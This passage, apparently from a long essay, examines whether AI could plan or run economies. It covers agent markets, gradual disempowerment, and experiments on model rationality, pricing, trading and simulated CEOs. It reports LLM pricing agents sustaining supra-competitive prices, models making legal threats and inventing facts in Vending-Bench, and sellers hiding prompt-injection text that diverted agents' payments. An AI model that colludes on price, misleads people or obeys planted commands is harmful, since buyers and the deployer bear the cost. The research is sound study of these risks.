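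A chain of cafés illustrates their formal model. Each local manager can work to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, and then bargains with the head office over the profits. If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, the manager should own the café. A manager who owns the café keeps it if the bargaining fails, and so has a reason to learn, while the head office works equally hard whoever owns the café.

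Once the knowledge can move, the answer depends on how much the cafés gain from common direction. Let λ be the factor by which this raises the payoff from effort, and α the share of the payoff that a manager could still obtain without the head office. The chain has N cafés, and the head office can keep track of K of them. Central ownership is then certain to produce more value if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1)).

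Take 100 cafés and an α of 20%. If the head office can follow only 25 of them, common direction must multiply the payoff by more than 4.8. If AI lets it follow all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. (Central ownership may also be better below these thresholds, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.)

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Mrs. Fields Cookies as early evidence. In the 1980s, its head office used software to tell shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. They also report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Most of that rise came before language models, and large retailers have other advantages, such as bargaining power over suppliers.

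Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move from the center to local businesses. A franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while the local café often just follows a manual. A café owner whose model can forecast demand and plan stock may no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of firms supports conclusions about command economies, and this doubt seems justified. Walmart plans its own operations, but its suppliers have other customers and its shoppers can go elsewhere. A planner that owned everything would have neither check on its prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore have a good answer to part of Hayek's argument, but Mises's problem remains unless the planner keeps a market for machines and materials.

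### Incentives and goals

A language model could fill some of the gaps in the tin table by asking every tin user in the world, on the same afternoon, how they would manage with a tenth less, which no planning board could do. It could also try out a policy in a simulated economy first. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to build such simulations, but finds that ones with validated economic mechanisms are still rare. It also explains that economies are harder to simulate than the motion of planets because what people believe about an economy changes how it behaves. For example, if a planner announces that tin may run short, factories will start hoarding it, and the shortage will arrive early.

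Interviews also give every factory a reason to call its whole order essential, because a factory that admits it could manage with less tin will receive less. Soviet managers similarly hid spare capacity because a good year brought them a higher target. A price discourages exaggeration, since whoever claims the tin has to pay for it. The planner could hold an auction instead, but that would bring back a market for tin.

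A language model could catch many lies by comparing claims with records, but it cannot find knowledge that nobody bothered to acquire. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's economic model, managers who do not own their cafés have less reason to study the neighbourhood, and the gains from coordination have to outweigh this loss. A head office that copies everything its managers know may therefore learn less from them later.

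Even complete and honest information would not settle the last row of the table. The tin could go into food cans, hospital equipment or ammunition. A market allocates it by how much each buyer can pay, which favours the rich. A plan requires a ranking of these uses, and citizens disagree about how to rank them. A model can calculate what people would have to give up under each ranking. If it is instructed simply to maximise welfare, whoever defined welfare has chosen the ranking.

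Electricity grids show that central computation can run part of an economy once people have dealt with information, incentives and goals. In much of the United States, every few minutes, grid operators use software to choose which power stations run, much as Lange imagined. The software has one agreed goal, to meet demand safely at the lowest cost, and few other parts of an economy have so clear a goal. The costs come from offers submitted by the power stations' owners, who earn money when their stations are chosen.

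### An economy of trading agents

Models could also run much of an economy without a planner. Every household and firm could have its own agent, and the agents could trade with one another. The economy would still have prices, and nobody would have to send their knowledge to a central office.

AI agents could change which jobs firms do for themselves. In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs, including those of finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe that agents could do all of this very cheaply, and they expect significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy.

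Suppose the kitchen firm delivers with its own van at 60 euros a kitchen. An independent driver charges 50, but finding one, agreeing terms and checking the delivery costs another 15, so the firm keeps the van. If an AI agent cuts the 15 euros to 3, the driver costs 53 and the firm sells the van. But if AI also plans the van's routes better and lowers the firm's own cost to 50, the firm keeps it. Firms should therefore shrink where AI makes it cheaper to deal with outsiders, and grow where it makes it cheaper to manage work in-house. The theory does not show which effect will be larger.

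Agents may also make it practical to combine central computation with individual choice. In a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each job seeker applies to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps its best applicants and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice, and so on until the rejections stop. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. Job seekers gain nothing by misstating their preferences. The procedure needs long rankings, which few people have the patience to write, but Shahidi and colleagues think that agents could compile them from a description in plain language.

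Cheap agents can also make a market worse. If a tailored job application costs almost nothing, everyone sends hundreds, and employers struggle to find the right person. Each applicant acts sensibly, but the result is bad for all of them. Charging for each application would help, and Shahidi and colleagues suggest a similar charge for social media posts. They also warn that an agent supplied by a shopping platform may steer its user towards whatever benefits the platform.

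A more basic worry is that a few companies build the models behind most agents. If a billion agents ran on three models, a flaw in one model would affect hundreds of millions of buyers at once. The three developers would hold much of the real authority, even though the economy would be formally decentralised. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig doubt that many agents would work better than one anyway, citing studies in which a single strong agent did at least as well as a group. But a group working on one task differs from a market, where a buyer and a seller want different prices and neither has much reason to trust an agent that works for both. Laboratory tests of agent markets have begun to show how such bargaining turns out.

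### How competition could remove people from control

People might gradually lose control over the economy under either a planner or a market of agents. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if no AI sought power and each one followed its instructions. They think economies and states serve people fairly well today mainly because economies and states depend on them. Around 60% of American national income pays for labour, and governments depend on taxpayers, and on officials and soldiers who can refuse an order.

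In one account, models begin to take over the economy when they make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies than managers do. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind, so they give it up. As AI replaces workers, wages shrink as a share of income, people have less to spend, and firms produce less for them. People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the change. States face similar pressure from rivals. A state that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue.

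Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Companies can use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, citizens become more dependent on a state that relies less on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay comfortable but have little say, and a severe one in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many struggle to meet basic needs.

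The first step fits the rule that a firm stops checking when a check costs more than it saves. A firm that follows this rule will ignore the public's loss of influence, because that loss doesn't appear in its accounts. But competition can also support oversight, because firms that dismiss their reviewers too early fail when mistakes are expensive and the firms have to pay for them.

Critics can object that people who lose their wages do not necessarily lose control. AI companies have owners, who collect the profits and can replace the management, so a small group of very powerful people might still steer the economy. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay wealthy through shares or state payments, but expect them to have less say in decisions. A shareholder who cannot follow what a company's models do is like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, who approves everything. Property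 also depends on a state that enforces it, and someone with no wage who loses their savings has nothing left to live on. The objection is convincing against the claim that nobody would be in control, but less reassuring for the many people who own little.

Another objection is that well-designed models would warn people in time. Warnings may not be enough, because a firm that slows down alone still loses to its rivals. Fishing fleets, for example, have knowingly depleted fish stocks. But governments have sometimes stopped this kind of competition by treaty, as they did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

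Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that society in this account slides towards catastrophe because feedback only makes things worse, while real societies also push back. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, the fear of losing control to AI could set off major conflict before any model had such control. Jedlička calls this kind of break a "social singularity".

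Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They argue that strikes lose their force when machines can do the work, and that AI surveillance could let a state stop protests before they grow. But these replies apply mostly to the later stages. Opposition can succeed while firms still need workers and governments still need votes, so the outcome depends largely on whether people object early enough. To help people notice, they propose several measurements, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount AI spends without supervision.

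### The precedent of independent central banks

Many democracies have deliberately given up direct control of one major economic decision, the setting of interest rates. A government that sets rates is tempted to cut them before an election, because jobs appear quickly and inflation comes later. Firms and workers learn to expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the jobs. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in 1977. Officials who don't stand for election can promise low inflation more credibly.

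Britain's arrangement dates from 1997. The government sets the inflation target, now 2%, and a committee of nine at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate and publishes its votes. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining the miss, what the committee is doing about it and how long that will take. The Treasury can overrule the Bank in extreme circumstances. On the five-level scale, the committee decides under supervision.

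This division of labour avoids much of the planning problem. Elected politicians still debate the goals, the committee gets a measurable target, and markets set nearly all other prices. Few national decisions are this simple. A budget, for example, has dozens of goals, which voters weigh differently. The duty to explain also has limits. British inflation passed 11% in October 2022, and the governor wrote the required letters and stayed in office.

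A model could work under the same kind of mandate, and researchers have already used models to simulate rate-setting committees. The open letter would be harder to replace. A model can write a persuasive letter, but the minister also needs to know whether the stated reasons actually led to the decision. A governor who signed the letter would have to understand the decision well enough to defend it before Parliament. Otherwise the model would in practice set interest rates, even though the governor kept the formal authority to do so.

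## Laboratory experiments on how models choose, set prices and bargain

A firm or central bank that hands a decision to a model needs to know how the model chooses. Economists already test how people choose by giving them a series of small problems with known prices and payoffs, then comparing their answers with a theoretical standard or with what most people do. Since 2023 researchers have given these tests to language models, first to single models and later to several models in one market.

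### Whether a model's choices fit together

Economists cannot see what a shopper wants, so they infer it from what the shopper buys, a method called revealed preference. If a shopper picks one basket when another would have cost no more, economists conclude that the shopper likes the first at least as much as the second.

Suppose apples cost 1 euro and oranges 2, and a shopper spends 10 euros on 2 apples and 4 oranges. The next day the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends 10 euros on 4 apples and 2 oranges. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost 8 euros, leaving 2 euros for more fruit. The choices contradict each other, because nobody who has a stable ranking of baskets and prefers more fruit to less would make both.

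An efficiency score measures how serious such contradictions are. Researchers count a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost less than a certain fraction of what the shopper spent, and the score is the highest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. Here the rejected baskets cost 8 euros and the shopper spent 10, so the score is 0.8 and the shopper wasted up to a fifth of the money. A score of 1 means the choices never conflict.

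Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods whose prices changed from round to round. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times and gave similar tasks to 347 people from a representative American sample.

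| What the points bought | People | Model | Model, prices reworded | Model, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

A high score is weak evidence of good judgement, although the first two columns of scores made the model look more rational than people. A furniture maker who spent the whole budget on varnish every month and never bought any wood would score a perfect 1. The model was also given every price and only had to divide points, whereas a real buyer has to find out the prices and work out what the workshop needs.

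The last two columns show how much the result depended on presentation. The original version stated how many units one point would buy, while the reworded one kept the same budgets but stated how many points one unit cost. With the rewording, the model's score fell below 0.7 when it divided money between itself and a stranger, and it tended to give more to whichever side had become more expensive. Offering a list of options instead of a free choice also lowered the scores. People became less consistent too, but by a smaller amount. Chen and colleagues suspect that when a task looked unfamiliar, the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split".

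Newer models have overcome part of this weakness. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.994 and 1.000. Offering a list of options lowered the scores of only the two small models, versions of Llama and Qwen. But in a separate set of games, several of them about sharing money, changing from an open question to a list altered the answers of all four models in about half of the games. A model can therefore choose consistently within each format but differently between them. A firm that tests a model only in conversation may not learn how it will choose from a drop-down menu on an order form.

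Chen and colleagues also found that the model's preferences hardly varied between runs, while people's varied widely. If thousands of investors delegated their savings to one model without describing their attitude to risk, they would probably all take similar risks, and might all try to sell at the same time.

### Human mistakes in models

Psychologists use other tests to look for particular errors. In one, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the certain $500. In the second part, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people now gamble. Yet both parts offer the same choice, between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000.

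In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 such questions to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. Six, like the one above, concerned preferences. The other ten concerned beliefs, such as the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads. They classed an answer as rational if it fitted standard economic theory and as human-like if it repeated the usual human error.

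Larger and newer models answered the belief questions more rationally but the preference questions more like people do. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, compared with two for its predecessor. It gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave mostly rational answers to eight belief questions and mostly human-like answers to three preference questions. Bini and colleagues suggest that more data and computing power make models better at statistics, while training on people's ratings teaches them people's preferences.

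Human-like preferences are sometimes appropriate in a model that decides for somebody else. An owner who hates losses may want a purchasing agent that avoids them. But the owner gains nothing from an agent that changes its choice when the same sums are described as losses instead of gains, and a supplier who knew about this could word its offers to exploit it.

The models also saw a chart of 40 past values and had to predict the next ones, as a buyer predicts demand. People usually expect a high or low value to persist for longer than it does, and the smaller models made the same mistake. The larger models did well when predicting one step ahead but made this mistake when predicting five steps ahead. When Bini and colleagues explained what kind of process had produced the numbers, the larger models' short-term forecasts got worse.

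Attempts to correct the preference and belief errors achieved little. A sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the rate of rational answers by 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating the best choice did not help on the three questions where Bini and colleagues tried it. Adding a summary of the classic research on human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the rate of rational answers by about 29%. A manager who gives a model a long list of warnings should check that the list helps.

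All 12 models are now several generations old, so a model of late 2026 may not give the same answers. Many of the questions are also decades old and widely printed in textbooks, so a correct answer may come from memory. The finding about long instructions probably remains the most relevant reason for testing, because it shows that advice that sounds helpful can make a model do worse.

### Models as stand-ins for people

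Some economists want models to copy human behaviour, including its errors. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) propose using models to try out experiments cheaply before running them on people. In a 1986 survey, about 82% of people said it was unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from 15 to 20 dollars after a snowstorm. Horton and colleagues put this scenario to GPT-4, giving it political views ranging from socialist to libertarian and varying the new price. The simulated socialists objected, the simulated libertarians were more tolerant, and larger increases drew more criticism.

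This research measures how well a model imitates people, so good results do not show that the model is fit to decide for them. A model that perfectly imitated an average shopper would also buy things the shopper regrets. The model's answers also varied less than a real population's. For about half of the combinations of price and political view, all 100 simulated people gave the same answer. A shop that tested a price increase on such simulated customers might learn the direction of the reaction but badly misjudge its size.

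In another of their experiments, which is more relevant to delegation, models had to divide money between two people. They chose equal shares when told to care only about equality, the largest total when told to care about efficiency, and the most they could get for themselves when told to care about themselves. With no such instruction, some models favoured efficiency and others tended towards selfishness. A deployer can therefore set a model's values with a sentence. Without that sentence, the model acts on values that come from its developer's training and differ from one model to the next.

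### Prices that rise without an agreement

A price depends on what rivals do, so tests with a single decision maker miss much of what matters. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let two copies of GPT-4 compete as sellers of similar products for 300 rounds. Each copy was given both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. It was not told how demand worked or that its rival was a machine, and the two could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating.

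The experiment's demand formula makes high prices hard to sustain. Each unit costs a seller 1. If both sellers charge 1.92, the price a monopolist would choose, each earns about 34 a round. If one cuts its price to 1.70 while the other stays at 1.92, the first earns about 41 and the other's profit falls to 22. If they keep undercutting each other until neither can gain by changing its price alone, each charges 1.47 and earns about 22. Customers benefit from this lower price, but the sellers can keep prices higher if each expects a price cut to start a price war.

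The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive price of 1.47, and how far above depended on a sentence or two in their instructions. Instructions that repeated that profit was what mattered led to profits close to a monopolist's. Instructions that pointed out that a lower price usually sells more led to an average price of 1.69. Fish and colleagues then told the second group to value early profits more than late ones, which in theory should encourage price cuts. The average price stayed at 1.69, and price wars came up more often in the models' notes.

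Fish and colleagues tested whether those notes affected the prices. They reran earlier rounds after replacing a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting the rival lowered them by 0.038. Each change is only around 5% of a monopolist's markup, which suggests that reasoning about avoiding price wars affects the models' prices but doesn't fully explain them.

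Similar results appeared in auctions where two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. They earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when their instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, compared with 0.6% when the instructions stressed that higher bids win more often. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the markets between them.

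The effect also appears in a newer model. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79. There is no reason to expect better reasoning to lower prices here, because a model that reasons well can predict that a price war would hurt the seller.

The number and variety of sellers matter more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) built a similar market in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

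| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Two short-sighted agents charged the competitive price. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely protected customers from high prices, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Real shops differ in their patience, data and software, so most markets are probably safer than the two-seller experiment suggests. The exceptions would be markets where two or three large sellers use the same model and buy the same market data.

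How the deployer sets up a model can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where every customer buys from whoever is cheaper. This should push prices close to cost, and it did in 25 of 28 pairings of older learning programs, though some needed millions of rounds. Language models that saw the full list of past prices and named one price each round kept prices high. Prices moved towards competitive levels when the models instead received a summary of their own past profits and only occasionally chose a range of prices for the software to draw from.

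Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator who examines only the model and its instructions will miss part of the cause. So will an owner who does the same to avoid overcharging customers. Asking the model is no substitute for testing it. GPT-4's answer to Fish and colleagues was that it would not help a merchant collude, although copies of it had kept prices high in their experiments. The behaviour may not be illegal, because competition law usually requires an agreement between sellers, and Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for that reason. Customers pay the higher price whether or not it is legal, and even if nobody in the firm intended it. Deployers can do something about it, since Keppo and colleagues found that agents using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini were sensitive to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion.

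### A market of buying and selling agents

In the pricing experiments, models had only one thing to decide. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents also had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want two particular dishes and a restaurant with parking. The customer's agent did not know which restaurants had parking, and the restaurants' agents did not know the customer's budget.

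Bansal and colleagues valued a suitable order at twice the average price of its items and an unsuitable one at zero. For example, a customer who wanted parking and dishes that cost 20 dollars on average gained 22 dollars if the agent bought them for 18 at a restaurant with parking, but lost 18 dollars if the restaurant had none.

When each agent received the three best-matching businesses, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search on their own, the leading models did worse but still beat a shopper who picks the cheapest matching menu without checking for parking. Conversations between agents therefore gave them useful information that a price list would have left out.

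As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so its result understates what it could do. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. This weakens one of the main economic hopes for agents, that they will compare far more offers than a person has time for.

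The agents also favoured the business that replied first. They accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever the third, so replying fast gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first acceptable offer can be sensible when offers are similar, but an agent has to wait for other offers to check that they are. If such agents became common, restaurants would gain more from faster software than from better food or lower prices. A deployer could reduce the problem without a better model by having the software block payment until the agent has collected three offers.

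Some businesses in the experiment cheated by inventing awards and reviews, or by hiding text in their descriptions that looked like a system command to choose them, an attack known as prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and hidden commands often diverted all of their payments to the cheating business. Resistance evidently varied widely between models available at the same time, so a firm cannot infer a model's resistance from the general progress of AI. Bansal and colleagues recommend that people keep control of high-stakes purchases.

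### Real belongings and unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 test in which agents traded goods that people owned. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices and how they wanted to bargain. Each employee's agent then had 100 dollars to spend in a market on the company's messaging system. The agents wrote the advertisements, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, which is the fifth level of delegation. They made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already had.

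Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and employees exchanged goods based on only one of the runs. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Because the same people offered the same goods in every run, Anthropic could compare what each model achieved.

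Employees with Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable because the average price was about 20 dollars. In one case, the same buyer paid 65 dollars for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and 38 dollars when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave those instructions.

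The employees did not notice the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Nearly half of participants said they would pay for such a service.

The experiment was small, the participants were volunteers from the company that makes the model, and nobody had much reason to cheat. The price differences were estimated from deals the agents chose to make, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the advantage if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Better models are now available, but the disadvantage came from the gap between the agents, so it could persist even if both sides of a future market use stronger ones.

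For a firm, the employees' failure to notice may be more worrying than the lost money. A supervisor who finds polite negotiations and reasonable prices in an agent's log has no reason to step in, and an owner who sees nothing wrong will not ask anyone to explain. Anthropic could see the difference only because it had sold the same bicycle more than once. An ordinary seller would know only that the bicycle sold for 38 dollars, and would need a second agent's valuation or a record of similar sales to discover that it could have sold for 65.

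## Simulated companies with a model as chief executive

A chief executive's decisions affect one another for months, whereas selling a folding bicycle takes only a few messages. Since 2025, researchers have put models in charge of simulated companies to test whether they can handle such connected decisions.

If the head of the kitchen firm cuts spending on customer support, the firm has more cash that week. Complaints rise a month later and orders fall a month after that, but by then the firm has also raised its prices and a rival has opened nearby, so the sales figures don't show which change reduced orders. Cash is also limited, so a sound investment can bankrupt the firm if the bills arrive before the revenue.

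Even a model that nearly always chooses well can be unfit to run a company, because the risk of ruin builds up over many decisions. A chief executive who makes one major decision a week makes 72 in 500 days. If each has a 2% chance of ruining the firm, the firm has only a 23% chance of surviving them all.

### A vending machine and a start-up

The first widely used test was Vending-Bench, in which the AI testing company Andon Labs gave models a simulated vending machine to run. In the original 2025 version, models invented facts, made legal threats and fell into loops from which they rarely recovered, according to *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026). In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and tries to end a simulated year with as much money as possible in its bank account. This version added difficulties such as dishonest suppliers, late deliveries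 and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, Futurism reported. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515. But newer models do not always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives an average of $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with $11,182 for its predecessor, Opus 5. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, four times Astra's result, but nobody has played that well.

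Running a vending machine gives a model fast feedback, because a bad price lowers sales the next day. YC-Bench (He et al.) therefore tests decisions with slower consequences. In three separate runs, each of 12 models managed a simulated start-up with $200,000 and eight employees for a year. The model accepts contracts from six clients and assigns employees to them, and the payroll grows with every completed contract. About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the model accepts one of their contracts, the work at least triples, and a missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee. The model can see only its last 20 turns, so it has to write anything else it needs in a notebook.

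Five models made a profit on average, and three of them ended with more than $1 million: Claude Opus 4.6 ($1.27 million), the Chinese model GLM-5 ($1.21 million) and GPT-5.4. The other seven finished with less money than they started with. According to He and colleagues, 47% of bankruptcies were due to a failure to recognise dishonest clients. Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and had usually identified these clients by its 25th turn, though in one run it later accepted a contract from a client on its blacklist.

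Other models wrote down the right rule and then ignored it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that it should take one contract at a time and check first that it could finish it. On the next turn it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. This is what He and colleagues treat as a gap between reasoning and execution, but their instructions had told every model to run several contracts at once when possible, so Sonnet may partly have been following them. Those instructions do not explain why xAI's Grok 4.20, with six days of cash left, took a contract from a client for whom it had never completed one successfully.

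### One run from data to result

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested 16 models on a more complicated company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the simulation runs for 500 days. The model sets prices and budgets, negotiates with corporate customers and has to infer what customers think from 19 database tables and simulated social media. Rivals keep improving, so customers expect more over time.

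In the best of their three runs, only three models ended above $1 million: Claude Fable 5 ($12.6 million), GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.3 million) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($2.4 million). Best-run results overstate how well an unreliable model is likely to do. Sol went bankrupt at around day 190 in both of its other runs, so an owner who put it in charge once would have had a good chance of losing everything.

In its best run, Fable 5 spent heavily on advertising, development and capacity, and its cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30. Nearly nine-tenths of its development money went on improvements for particular groups of customers, which rivals in the simulation copy more slowly than general improvements. By day 469 it had $12,587,222 and 7,061 customers.

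With a month left, Fable had to decide how much to keep spending on service. Cutting too early would drive away customers who were about to pay, but spending to keep customers past the last day would be a waste. The database showed that 2,067 customers were due to renew the following week and would owe a total of $348,593. Fable wrote a program that calculated the company's profit at different renewal rates. At 85%, the company would take in about $294,000 and spend about $286,000, mostly on computing, for a profit of $8,500. At 65%, it would lose $52,700. By the same formula, the week was worth running at full quality if at least 82% renewed.

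Fable's plan kept the service going while cutting weekly spending on operations from $35,000 to $7,000 over five weeks. If renewals collapsed, Fable would switch to a cheaper service. Its central forecast for the end of the run was about $12,603,000, and it finished with $12,630,078. The forecast was close because nearly all the money was already in the bank. Fable had predicted a gain of about $16,000 for the last month, and the actual gain was about $43,000.

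The scoring encourages this kind of endgame because only the final cash counts, whereas a real owner would usually prefer a company that still had customers. Sol's best run had no customers left by day 420 and still came second.

Models have also improved quickly on this benchmark. GPT-5.5, the version before Sol, finished its best run with $33,260. But success in one business does not reliably predict success in another. Fable 5 averaged about $5,700 on Vending-Bench 2, roughly half as much as Claude Opus 4.7, whose best CEO-Bench run ended with $70,620. The software used to run a model also affects its results. Fable and Sol both did worse when Chen and colleagues ran them in Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools made by the models' developers, than in a simpler set-up.

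### The fixed rule that came fourth

A simple program without a language model finished CEO-Bench with $15.8 million, more than any model. It charged fixed prices, concentrated on one group of customers and adjusted its capacity to recent use. But the contest was unfair, because Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the program on the same sequence of random events used to test the models, and kept the best. They also gave it the most effective advertising channel, which the models had to discover.

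In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer comparison. Eight companies, each starting with $500,000, competed for the same customers for 500 simulated days. Once a week, each chief executive set prices, stock levels and budgets. Eight different models ran the companies in the first run, and a fixed rule replaced each model in turn in eight further runs. Yan and colleagues repeated all nine runs in three markets with different random events, so each model, and the rule, ran a company 24 times. An executive's score was the company's final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the company's starting value.

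| Rank | Chief executive | Average profit or loss | Bankruptcies in 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | +$116,900 | 0 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,400 | 0 |
| 3 | Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0 |
| 4 | Fixed rule | −$47,300 | 0 |
| 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 1 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,800 | 0 |
| 7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,300 | 3 |
| 8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,400 | 3 |
| 9 | Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,900 | 9 |

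The rule sells three products at their catalogue prices of $40, $75 and $135 and restocks them to 150, 100 and 50 units. Each day it spends $50 on improving the middle product, $50 on advertising to mainstream customers, $25 on reliability and $50 on support. It would stop spending on product improvement and advertising if cash fell to $50,000, but cash never went below $426,708. The rule does not use its own sales or its rivals' prices. Its spending on these four items totals only $87,500 over the whole run, which probably explains much of its safety.

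Yan and colleagues chose the fixed-rule strategy by comparing 24 versions that differed in prices, target customers, spending and the cash level at which spending stopped. Each version ran one company against eight others that also followed fixed rules, in three markets not used in the main test. The winner earned $72,065 on average, and $79,496 in three further markets. It lost money against language models, as did most of the models.

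The fixed rule makes it possible to estimate what a model's judgement is worth. In one of the three markets, Yan and colleagues also tested an executive that never changed the company's starting settings. Astra ended about $230,000 ahead of this executive, and the fixed rule, in the same position, ended about $101,000 ahead. The rule therefore achieved more than two-fifths of Astra's advantage without using any sales reports. Claude Sonnet 5 ended $132,000 behind the executive that changed nothing, and ByteDance's Doubao ended $338,000 behind.

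Only Astra and Sol clearly beat the rule. Qwen made a small profit, but it lost money in two of three runs of the same market and did worse than the rule in one of them. However, some of the models that lost to the rule are small, cheap versions, and the test did not include Anthropic's Opus or Fable models.

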